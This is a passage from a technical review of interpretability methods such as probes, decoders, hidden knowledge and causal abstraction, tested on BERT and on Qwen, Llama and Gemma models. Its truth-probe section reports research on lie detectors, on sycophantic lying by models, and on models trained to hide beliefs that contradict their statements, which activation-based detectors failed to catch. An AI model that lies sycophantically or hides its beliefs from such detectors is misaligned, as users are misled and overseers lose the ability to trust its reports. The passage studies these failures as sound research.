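BERT's own attention heads may not use the information the probe extracts. When Pimentel and colleagues took the weights from those heads and applied only the fourth step, none of the heads produced anything that strongly resembled a parse tree. The links may be spread across the heads, with each head tracking only some of them. But BERT could have learned the probe's K and Q matrices and apparently did not. The 28.0 bits are an upper limit on what such a head extracts, and Pimentel and colleagues leave open how far BERT's actual use falls below that limit.

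Researchers have found a similar gap in human vision. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), Grootswagers and colleagues (2018) could decode an object's category from large parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object.

### Three versions of the standard

The attention-head probe copies only one component of the network. A decoder could instead copy everything after the probed layer, either with the learned weights or with the same structure and newly trained weights. A simpler alternative uses one linear step at every layer, on the assumption that the network's next operation begins with weighted sums. These decoders give different results for how usable information changes with depth.

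R_k is the complete state of layer k, meaning its activations at all tokens, and R_L is the state of the last layer. The layers after k compute the function F_k, so F_k(R_k) = R_L. A linear readout g turns the last layer's activations into probabilities for the property Z.

With frozen later layers, researchers train only g. The decoder's guess is g(F_k(R_k)), which equals g(R_L) no matter which layer it started from. The lowest average penalty is therefore the same at every layer, and

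I_frozen(R_k → Z) = I_linear(R_L → Z) for every k

This measure therefore gives every layer the same score as a linear probe on the last layer, so plotting it by layer cannot show where the network computed anything.

With retrained later layers, the decoder can be any function that those layers and a linear readout could compute with some choice of weights. Let m be a layer after k. A decoder for R_k can begin with the network's actual layers from k + 1 to m and continue with any decoder permitted for R_m. As before, a processing step adds no usable information for decoders that can perform it themselves, so

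I_retrained(R_k → Z) ≥ I_retrained(R_m → Z)

Usable information never rises with depth, because the decoder family has one fewer layer of computation left at each step.

Neither result holds when the decoders come from a fixed linear family. A linear probe at layer k cannot reproduce the nonlinear operations between layers k and m, so usable information can rise when a layer performs a useful computation and fall when a later layer discards the result.

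The three differ on y, the exclusive-or of two independent fair bits, a and b. Suppose a network's first layer holds a and b, the second also holds their product, and the last keeps only a. The table shows the usable information about y in bits, assuming each layer could be retrained to compute a product or any weighted sum.

| Activations | Frozen later layers | Retrained later layers | Linear probe |
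|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a, b, ab | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a (last layer) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three columns agree in the last row, because no later layers remain and each decoder is a linear readout. If the last layer kept all three numbers instead, the frozen column would be 1 in every row, including the first, where the network has not yet computed the product. Only the linear column would show the change between the first two layers.

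The attention-head probe is more powerful than the linear probe, but its decoder family is also the same at every layer, which is why its results could peak in the middle of BERT.

### Reading one word at a time

These derivations assume that the decoder receives the activations at all tokens, but many probes receive only one token's vector. The argument for retrained layers then fails, because attention in layers k + 1 to m uses activations from other tokens, which the decoder does not have. Even an unlimited decoder can then find more information at a later layer, as with the vector for "cabinet".

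The flat line for frozen layers also disappears unless the researcher supplies the other tokens' activations, in which case the decoder's input is again the complete state.

Questions that combine two facts show this movement between words. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where a model has to identify John Lennon before it can answer "Yoko Ono". They decoded activations by having the model describe them in words. When LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly and they could decode the intermediate name, the name first appeared at layer 7.7 on average in the vector for the word corresponding to "Imagine", and at layer 18.2 in the vector for the final word. A researcher who decoded only the final word's vector might conclude that the model worked out the name in its middle layers, when it had done so earlier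 at another word.

Linear probe scores that rise with depth are ambiguous in the same way. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained a linear probe at each layer of Qwen3-4B to predict how many more tokens the model would write while solving maths problems. The average error fell through the middle layers and levelled off at around 80 tokens in the upper third. The probe did poorly at the input layer, which indicates that the current token alone does not determine the answer. But the error could have fallen because computation made the remaining length easier to read, because attention gathered information from other tokens, or both.

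### What retraining gives away

Retrained later layers overstate what the network knows because they can learn things the network never did. The problem is clearest at the input, where every layer is a later layer. The decoder family then contains every function the architecture can compute, regardless of the weights the network has learned. A trained network and an untrained copy have the same input and the same decoder family, so in theory they have the same usable information.

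Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, trained three kinds of decoder for parse trees on BERT and on a copy with all its weights reset. The first retrained the whole network. The second added a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer to the frozen network. The third, their own subnetwork probe, set some of BERT's weights to zero, left the rest unchanged, and trained an output step to read the result. They scored each decoder by the percentage of words given the correct parent and relation.

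| Method | Trained BERT | Reset BERT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining everything | 89.9 | 74.5 | 15.5 |
| Nonlinear probe | 76.7 | 42.8 | 33.8 |
| Subnetwork probe | 86.9 | 39.8 | 47.0 |

Retraining gave the highest score on BERT, but it also reached 74.5% on a reset network that had learned nothing. The subnetwork probe scored nearly as high on BERT and much lower on the reset network, so its score on BERT depends far more on what BERT had learned.

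The 15.5-point difference for retraining may look inconsistent with the theory, which predicts none. It arises because the theory refers to the best weights the architecture allows, while an experiment finds only the weights that training reaches from a given start with limited data. Pimentel and colleagues break the measured penalty down accordingly:

measured penalty = H(Z | R) + limits of the family + imperfect training + sampling error

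A researcher sets the second term by choosing a decoder family. With a family as large as the whole of BERT, that term is probably small compared with the error from imperfect training. The result would then mostly reflect how well the training went, and Pimentel and colleagues warn that such an analysis may be vacuous.

Imperfect training can even break the rule that usable information never rises with depth. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) froze the lower layers of an eight-layer image classifier, then reset the upper layers and retrained them on the same task. The original upper layers showed that full performance was possible, but retraining failed to recover it when the cut was in the middle of the network. The paper attributes this to neighbouring layers that had adapted to each other in ways the upper layers could not relearn alone. Cuts near the top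 reduced performance less, so a plot of these scores against depth would dip in the middle and then rise.

### What frozen layers miss

Frozen later layers avoid this overestimate, but they can fail to extract information that other parts of the same network could use. Biran and colleagues tested questions that models got wrong despite answering both component questions correctly. For example, a model might correctly name the performer of "Imagine" and John Lennon's spouse, but fail to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". The researchers copied an activation vector from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same word, then ran the model on from there. This method, which they call back-patching, gives the model a second pass through some of its layers without changing any weights.

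Across six models, back-patching produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of these failed questions. These rates count a question as solved if any pair of layers worked, so they don't measure how accurate a usable method would be. Even so, the layers that normally came next had failed to extract an answer that the model's own weights could produce from the same vector.

Biran and colleagues argue that the failures occur because a model identifies the intermediate name in its early layers and only then needs the second fact, which the remaining layers may no longer contain. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, dispute that models generally work through such questions in sequence. For questions combining four facts, they could decode the final answer from Llama 3 8B at layer 4.2 on average, but the first intermediate name only at layer 5.6. They found no such reversal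 for questions combining two facts, the only kind that Biran and colleagues tested. This weakens the sequential account as a general theory, but back-patching succeeded whichever account is right.

Frozen layers can also miss information that light training would make available for a new task. Cao and colleagues' nonlinear probe scored 76.7% on parsing when it read the output of BERT's frozen layers. Switching off some of BERT's neurons, without changing the remaining weights, raised this to 86.9%. In the coarsest version of their method, they chose only whether to keep or delete each of 72 large weight matrices, and still reported high accuracy on parsing and part-of-speech tagging once they had trained the output step. A standard that denies BERT this knowledge would be too strict for someone adapting it to a new task. But the information may be irrelevant to explaining how BERT predicts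 words, because BERT does not normally run with those parts missing.

A decoder that relies on the network's frozen later layers also cannot detect a property that the last layer discards, because everything must pass through that layer. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) cites Skean and colleagues (2025), who found that middle layers of language models often have stronger representations than the last. Such a decoder cannot detect this advantage.

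The new linear readout alone makes the frozen standard more lenient than the network's own output. In one condition of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the last layer identified the correct answer in 73.9% of the trials on which the model had output the wrong one, 37 times the chance rate. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) tracks this kind of gap across layers by comparing a linear probe with the model's own output step, which has no newly trained weights.

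### A small adapter in front

Between freezing the later layers and retraining them, there is a compromise called model stitching. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, connect the lower layers of one network to the frozen upper layers of another through a small trained layer, usually a linear one. If r is the function computed by the lower layers, A is the network that supplies the upper ones, and s is the trained layer, they look for the lowest error of

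A_after k(s(r(x)))

over all permitted choices of s. The stitching penalty is this error minus A's original error. A penalty of 3 points means that replacing A's first k layers with r costs at most 3 points of accuracy.

The adapter can correct differences that do not matter, such as two networks storing the same features in a different order. The frozen layers after it act as a powerful nonlinear decoder, so the method works better than linear probes at early layers, where classes are not yet linearly separable. Bansal and colleagues found that image classifiers with different random starting weights could be stitched together with at most 3 points of extra error. Stitching in an untrained network added a lot of error at deep layers but only a little at early ones. When they instead froze the lower layers of an untrained network and fully retrained the upper ones, this test could fail to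 distinguish the untrained network from a trained one.

A low stitching penalty does not mean that two sets of activations contain the same information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched clustered random noise into networks trained to recognise handwritten digits or photographs. If each cluster corresponds to one class, the adapter only has to map each cluster to activations that the later layers classify correctly. Such noise contains the class label but no other information about the image, and an image classifier's later layers may need only the label. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes the problem to ordinary stitching ignoring invariances, which are changes to an input that don't affect a model's response.

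## Does a network know facts that its answers leave out?

Factual questions are a good test of decoders because researchers can check both a language model's answer and a probe's prediction against the same known fact. A model may name the wrong manufacturer for a bus while a probe on its activations identifies the right one. The model then counts as knowing the fact if the probe is the decoder, but not if its own output is.

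### Knowledge as ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, treat a fact as known to the extent that a model ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. Take a question with a set A of correct answers, including different wordings, and a set B of plausible wrong ones. A function S gives each answer a score. Then

K = (number of pairs a, b with S(a) > S(b)) / (|A| × |B|)

where a comes from A and b from B. K is 1 if every correct answer beats every wrong one, and about 0.5 if the scores are random.

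K depends on the score S. An external score may use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score may use the model's activations. The model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three external scores. Two were the probability of generating the answer, with and without an adjustment for length. The third, P(True), was the probability that the model answers yes when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. The internal score was the output of a linear probe on the model's activations after the model had processed the question and the proposed answer.

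One of their questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
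| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, so Gemma counts as knowing this fact perfectly under K, which measures only the order. But the probe gives all six answers a probability below one half, so as a yes-or-no classifier it would reject the correct ones too.

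The full study tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the reference answer if it was missing. Another language model judged which answers were correct. The probe had a higher average K than any external score for every model and type of question. Its K was on average 40% higher than the best external score's, but the gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, so the models were better at recognising correct answers than at producing them.

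There is less reason than usual to worry that the probe, rather than the network, supplied the knowledge. A linear probe cannot work out whom someone married, and Gekhman and colleagues removed training questions that might have revealed test answers. The probe could still have learned some general cue that correlates with correct answers.

### Answers the models never produced

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9%, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it. That figure falls to 7.2% if the count includes only questions where no other correct wording appeared and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

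Luck is an unlikely explanation, at least for the spouse questions, where the reported totals imply roughly 200 candidates per question. The probe's training also makes the result more convincing. Its correct examples were each model's top answers and its incorrect ones came from more random sampling, so it could have learned to favour the model's high-probability answers. If it had, it would have ranked an answer the model never generates near the bottom.

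However, these cases show recognition rather than recall, because the probe reads activations that the model computes after it has been given the right answer. A person who can't name an actor but can pick the name from a list knows something, though less than a person who can name the actor unprompted. Generated answers alone are the right test of whether the model can produce a fact when asked, but they are too strict a test of whether its weights contain the fact.

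Choosing the answer that the probe ranked highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy modestly, from 21.2% for the models' default answers to 23.7%. A perfect selector would have reached 44.3%, so the probe often ranked a wrong answer above a correct one. With the reference answer added to the candidates, the probe's top-ranked answer was right 32.0% of the time.

### Where the signal sits

A probe's accuracy also depends on which token it is applied to. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained linear probes to predict whether a model's own answer was right. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the tokens of "Hartford" determine whether the answer is right. For Mistral 7B Instruct on general-knowledge questions, a probe had an AUROC of 0.85 at the last of these tokens and 0.71 at the last token of the whole response. The best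 score based on output probabilities was 0.75. The signal was already fairly strong at the end of the question, weakened as the response began, and peaked at the answer itself.

Orgad and colleagues also used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions where the model usually answered wrongly or gave inconsistent answers.

The probes transferred poorly to other tasks. Across ten datasets, most did better than chance on data they had not seen, but Orgad and colleagues counted a reversed signal as a success, and the probes had little advantage over output probabilities alone. Transfer worked better between tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. They concluded that models have several skill-specific truthfulness signals instead of a universal one. A probe's success on one dataset therefore doesn't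 establish that the model represents truth in general.

### What a truth probe may learn instead

A probe trained on true and false statements learns whatever separates the two groups, which may not be truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), for example, trained probes on simple factual statements. From the fourth layer on, the probes were almost perfect on statements of that kind, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated versions was close to zero, meaning that they scored nearly every true negated statement below the false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier found, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, that probes trained on plain statements failed on negated ones.

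A probe that checked only whether two names belong together would behave this way. It would correctly accept "Paris is in France" but would also accept "Paris is not in France". Truth here is the exclusive-or of two features, whether the names match and whether the statement contains "not", and early layers may represent only the first linearly. It would therefore be too generous to say that the early layers represent truth, but this criticism does not apply to the middle layers, where the probe did transfer to negated statements.

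Training without labels might seem to avoid the problem. Contrast-consistent search, a method by Burns and colleagues (2022), pairs each question with the answers "yes" and "no" and looks for a probe whose probabilities for the two, p⁺ and p⁻, are confident and add up to 1. It minimises

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

A probe for truth would make this penalty zero, but so would many other probes. Let h be 1 if the question mentions an animal and 0 otherwise, and let p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the penalty is zero even though the probe ignores truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that arbitrary features satisfy the method's consistency conditions. In their experiments, unsupervised methods found whatever feature was most prominent. A linear probe can behave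 this way only if the exclusive-or of h and the yes-or-no answer is linearly decodable, and Marks found that such combinations often are in Llama.

Farquhar and colleagues expect future unsupervised methods to have the same trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates. Probes trained with labels do too. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and tested eight published probes using a collection of 8,916 responses. Many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when they had to separate correct from incorrect answers by the same character.

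Defenders of truth probes can reply that a failed probe doesn't prove that the model lacks a general representation of truth. Suppose a model follows an instruction to state the opposite of the truth in every training example. The truth then determines the instructed answer, so held-out data of the same kind can't distinguish a probe that tracks one from a probe that tracks the other. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity and reports that truth can remain linearly recoverable even when a truth probe fails. The failure alone is therefore not enough to conclude that the model no longer represents the truth. The remedy is to test probes on cases where tracking the truth and tracking the alternative would give different results.

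In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), results on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, were mixed. Probes transferred well among five types of truth but failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. The paper adds that poor transfer between particular probes does not rule out a direction that works across domains. Transfer between sycophancy and the other types was much better before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training may therefore have moved these signals further apart.

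Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion weights. When prompts induced the models to lie, the detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney also trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said, and confirmed the beliefs from the models' written reasoning. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models. A detector that read the written reasoning kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up there. Cooney concluded that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what models believe.

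### Knowledge behind a bad threshold

Comparing a probe with a model's answers may also overstate how hidden the model's knowledge is. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave models a set of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed from them. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES in all 1,200 cases, although half the conclusions did not follow.

They then looked at the margin, the output score for YES minus the score for NO. It was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but it was always positive, and its average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Moving the cut-off from zero to a fitted value raised accuracy from 50% to 81% on forms of argument left out of the fitting. Including four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect.

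| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of a linear probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's mainly because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. For the smallest model, the written answer is far too strict a test of what it knows. The probe outperformed the margin by 0.076 in the smallest model and by only 0.008 in the largest, so most of what the probe found was already in the output scores.

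The probe's high score overstates how well Qwen3-0.6B checks arguments. A probe still reached an AUROC of 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises, because many invalid conclusions sounded less plausible. When invalid conclusions used the same words with the roles swapped, removing the premises lowered AUROC from 0.915 to 0.592, which is better evidence that the model took the premises into account.

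A misplaced cut-off cannot explain Gekhman and colleagues' results, because K depends only on the order of the scores. Their closest counterpart to the margin, P(True), still did much worse than the probe. Recalling facts may differ from checking arguments in this respect, but two features of the comparison also favoured the probe. The probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while P(True) involved no training. The model also had to answer the P(True) prompt with the letter A or B instead of a word. Villuri and colleagues found that arbitrary letter labels could reverse the margin in larger models, with an AUROC as low as 0.03. These experiments don't show how much of the 40% gap would remain with a trained score on the output probabilities and a better prompt.

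When models write their own answers, a probe's success may also reflect visible features of the text. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions and found that ten such features, including length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as hidden-state probes did. Their models often failed by writing fragments, which made the errors easy to see. Visible features are a less plausible explanation for Gekhman and colleagues' results with short names, but they could explain results with longer answers.

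### How much is in the output scores?

A model's written answer is only a small part of its output, which also includes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, tested how much logits reveal about an image. They showed three vision-language models computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects and asked for a one-word answer on whether a particular object was there. They then trained linear probes on the models' activations and on different numbers of logits.

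These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The first two rows give accuracy for an object named in the question, and the last gives the average error in counting the other objects.

| Property | Chance | Top 2 scores | 20 visible scores | 30–40 scores | 500–600 scores | Activations, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 12% | 14% | 48% | 84% | 85% | 85% |
| Size | 50% | 56% | 67% | 73% | 87% | 89% |
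| Number of other objects | 2.00 | 1.78 | 1.55 | 1.51 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

The top two scores, for "yes" and "no", contain little information beyond the answer. A few hundred scores reveal almost as much about the named object as the activations do, including properties not mentioned in the question. In ordinary photographs, 13 scores per layer of the model were enough to detect with 92% accuracy whether a person was present when the question was about something else, compared with 94% for the activations.

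The column of 20 visible scores represents commercial services that reveal only the top 20 scores for each response. With those scores, probes still decoded colour much better than chance, but their accuracy at detecting a person in photographs fell to 58%. Probes did better than chance after as few as 100 queries, which makes this a privacy concern as well as a measurement question.

The overlap between scores and activations follows from a step in Lee and Kondor's argument for linear probes. If the output weights W ignore no direction in the last layer's activations h, some matrix L recovers h from the scores s, so h = Ls. Llama 3 8B, for example, has about 128,000 scores and only 4,096 activations. A linear probe w · h on the last layer is then also a linear probe on the scores:

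w · h = w · (Ls) = (Lᵀw) · s

Probabilities determine the scores up to a shared constant, which generally does not prevent this recovery.

The output is a narrow standard only if researchers restrict how they read it. One family of decoders reads the word the network writes, another reads the margin between two tokens, and a third consists of probes trained on all the token scores. The third can be as permissive as a probe on the last layer. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as hidden when an internal score beats every external one. If the external scores include all linear functions of the token scores, nothing that a linear probe reads from the last layer can count as hidden. Only information that is easier to read at an earlier layer could qualify. Gekhman and colleagues found knowledge that three standard external scores missed, but their definition requires a comparison with every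 external score.

Fedzechkina and colleagues report that the leaked properties did not in practice change the probability of "yes" or "no". A probe's success on the output scores is therefore not enough to show that the model used the number of other objects to answer.

### Evidence that could separate the verdicts

To test whether a probe detects something specific to a model, researchers can train another probe on a different model's activations. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from the question alone to predict whether a model would answer correctly. On the full test sets, probes on other models generally did as well as probes on the model itself. The probes may have been detecting question difficulty, since the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions.

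The researchers therefore tested the same probes on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On two sets of factual questions, four models' own probes had an AUROC advantage of 0.015 to 0.034, averaged over layers, but they had no such advantage on mathematics. The models included Qwen3-32B, which is several times larger than those in Gekhman and colleagues' study. These results support the existence of a small model-specific signal about factual recall, but a probe can predict whether a model will answer correctly without identifying the right answer.

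Giving a model part of an answer tests recall more directly. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) supplies the first token of the correct answer and lets the model produce the rest. For comparison, it supplies the first tokens of wrong answers of the same type that were equally likely beforehand. If the correct token helps a model complete an answer it could not otherwise give, the improvement cannot come from a shortcut learned by a probe, because the test uses no trained probe. The paper cites Calderon and colleagues (2026), who found that recall, rather than storage of facts, limits frontier models.

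Training data could provide a further check. *LUMOS* (2026) objects that studies of a model's outputs and activations rarely compare their conclusions with its training data. Suppose a probe ranks a singer's husband first among 200 names. If the training data mention the marriage, the model may well have stored it. If they don't, the ranking more likely reflects cues such as nationality or age, and calling it knowledge of the marriage would overstate the result.

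## Can interventions show which decoder is right?

Training data can show whether a network had the chance to store a fact, but not whether the network uses what a probe finds in its activations. Researchers hope interventions can show whether it does. Suppose a nonlinear probe reads a property from the activations, and changing that property there changes the output as predicted. This result would answer the objection that only the probe worked out the property, because the network's own later layers produced the new output.

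Two studies from 2021, cited in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, had already given evidence that probes are a poor guide to what a network uses. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy found that networks can encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy on a property does not necessarily track how important that property is to the network's behaviour.

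### Removing a property

In amnesic probing, a method from Elazar and colleagues, the researcher removes a property from the activations, runs the rest of the network and measures how much its behaviour changes. If a probe reads the property easily but removing it has no effect, the property is present but apparently unused.

A simple way to remove a property is to train a linear probe and delete the direction it relies on. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, each activation vector h becomes

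h_new = h − (w · h) w

The probe then gives every input the same score. Other directions may still encode the property, so the researcher can train another probe and repeat the deletion until no linear probe does better than guessing.

This procedure only removes what a linear probe can find. In one version of the cabinet network, the later layers combine *a* and *b* and always pick the right verb. A log-linear probe trained on the four kinds of sentence ends up with weights of zero, so there is no direction to delete. The network still chooses the right verb, and the researcher might be too strict and conclude that it does not use the subject's number.

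The rest of the network can also distort the result. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* cites Rushing and Nanda (2024), who found that when they removed attention heads from a language model, later components partly compensated. A model may therefore depend on a component even if removing it has little effect. An intervention can also overstate a part's contribution. When neuroscientists temporarily silenced a song region in zebra finches, the birds' singing broke down at once, but permanent damage to the same region caused only passing deficits. The sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits as well.

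### Swapping one variable

An intervention is a stricter test if the researcher predicts what the output will change to. Causal abstraction is a framework for making such predictions. The researcher writes down an algorithm that the network might be running, changes one of the algorithm's variables, makes the matching change inside the network, and compares the two outputs.

The hierarchical equality task is a small example. Its input is four items. The algorithm sets v₁ to +1 if the first two are equal and −1 if they differ, and sets v₂ the same way for the last two. It outputs "yes" if v₁ = v₂ and "no" otherwise.

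The researcher picks two inputs, called the base and the source. Let the base be A, A, B, C, so that v₁ = +1, v₂ = −1 and the output is "no". Let the source be D, E, F, F, so that v₁ = −1, v₂ = +1 and the output is also "no". If the algorithm runs on the base but takes v₁ from the source, both variables are −1 and the output is "yes". A network that runs this algorithm should also switch to "yes" when it receives the source's v₁. It cannot produce "yes" by copying the source's answer, which was "no".

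Finding v₁ in the network is difficult. Suppose a layer has two activations, p = v₁ + v₂ and q = v₁ − v₂, and the later layers output "yes" when p is further from zero than q. The base gives p = 0 and q = 2, and the source gives p = 0 and q = −2. Copying either activation from the source leaves the output at "no", because neither is v₁.

An alignment map φ solves this by re-describing the activations. Here it can be

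z₁ = (p + q) / 2, z₂ = (p − q) / 2

which recovers v₁ and v₂. The base becomes (+1, −1) and the source (−1, +1). Copying z₁ from the source into the base gives (−1, −1), and converting back gives p = −2 and q = 0, so the network answers "yes". In general,

h_new = φ⁻¹(z₁ from the source, everything else from the base)

The map must be invertible so that the researcher can convert the altered description back into activations. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps, on input pairs held out from training, for which the network gives the same output as the algorithm.

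Researchers rarely know the map φ in advance. Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger and colleagues, keeps the network's weights fixed and trains φ so that the network's outputs after each swap match the algorithm's as often as possible. The map is therefore trained on the correct answers, like a probe, and the researcher has to choose which family of maps to allow. Geiger and colleagues used rotations, which are linear.

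### A map for every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens when φ can be any invertible function. They prove that a perfect map then exists between any network and any algorithm, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all texts and all digital images can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
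- At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task, so it agrees with the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

The last assumption limits "any algorithm" to algorithms that give the right answers, which still leaves many incompatible accounts of how a network reaches those answers.

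The proof works by building a map that does the algorithm's work. Because activations identify the input, φ can rewrite each activation vector as a row of serial numbers. If the base is input number 17 and the source is number 42, then

φ(h_base) = (17, 17, 17, …) and φ(h_source) = (42, 42, 42, …)

The coordinate assigned to v₁ determines v₁, but only because it determines everything about the input. Copying it from the source into the base gives (42, 17, 17, …). No input produces this combination naturally, so we can choose which activations φ⁻¹ maps it to.

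The combination determines the algorithm's output, which depends on v₁ from input 42 and everything else from input 17. If that output is "yes", φ⁻¹ sends the combination to an unused activation vector for which the later layers output "yes". An unused vector is always available because the inputs and their recombinations can be listed one by one, while the vectors that produce a given answer are too numerous for even an infinite list.

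The network contributes very little to this success, because everything specific to the algorithm is in φ. Its early layers only have to keep inputs distinct, like Hewitt's "id" box, and its later layers only have to be able to produce each answer.

Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as an extreme form of overfitting, and the theorem does not prove that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. The theorem's assumptions can also fail. For instance, some networks cannot produce every output, although research on language models suggests that this is rare in practice. Still, the theorem shows that a perfect match is uninformative unless researchers restrict the maps.

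### Random networks that pass the test

To see whether learned maps behave similarly, Sutter and colleagues trained a three-layer network with 16 units per layer on hierarchical equality until it was over 99% accurate. With linear maps, interchange-intervention accuracy dropped substantially in the third layer. A researcher might infer that the network no longer kept v₁ and v₂ separate there. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect at every layer, so it no longer indicated where the computation happens.

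The most complex maps also reached over 80% on a network with random weights, which could not do the task at all.

For one algorithm, which stores the first item itself instead of a comparison and does everything else in a single step, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every family of maps. The theorem guarantees a perfect map if its assumptions hold. When the researchers reduced the training set from 1,280,000 swaps to 1,000, the nonlinear map matched over 99% of the swaps it had trained on, so it could memorise a small set but apparently lacked the capacity to fit the large one. The theorem's maps can therefore be far too hard to learn in practice, even for a network with 16 units per layer.

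The larger experiment used Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. It outputs the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA. Of the four model sizes tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task.

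With nonlinear maps, interchange-intervention accuracy was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size, even though these models had learned no English. The two small models that failed the task even after full training could also be aligned with the algorithm, though less accurately than their random versions. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with five other versions of the 410-million-weight model, they found no alignment for one of them and suspected that they had not trained the map well enough.

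The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, so it does not cover matches with a network that cannot. These matches probably occur because the test pairs inputs at random, so the base and the source are almost never the same input. When they are the same, a swap changes nothing, and a network that answers that input wrongly must fail. For all other pairs, the map can move the activations to values that produce the right answer.

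Training made simpler maps sufficient. The 410-million-weight model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A nonlinear map with eight layers was near-perfect before training began and throughout it. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and linear maps came close only when the model was fully trained. The linear maps' accuracy roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task. This pattern suggests that training puts the variable into a form that is easier to manipulate, which fits the description-length result that trained activations are easier to learn from than random ones. Sutter and colleagues say the pattern inclines them to think that networks store features linearly, but that they cannot formally justify the inference. They also found linear maps whose interchange-intervention accuracy was higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may partly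 learn the task.

The most useful check used new names. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new, but their names could also appear in the training sentences. When the researchers used separate sets of names for training and testing, they could no longer find an alignment for the random model. For the trained model, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the linear one reasonably accurate. Evidently the random model's map had learned how to handle particular names, while the trained model's maps relied on something in the model that applied to names in general.

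This is better evidence than a held-out score on familiar names, and it does not require researchers to ban nonlinear maps. But they must decide which kinds of new input a map should handle, since one that generalises to new names could still fail on longer sentences or a different verb.

### Gender that controls the verb

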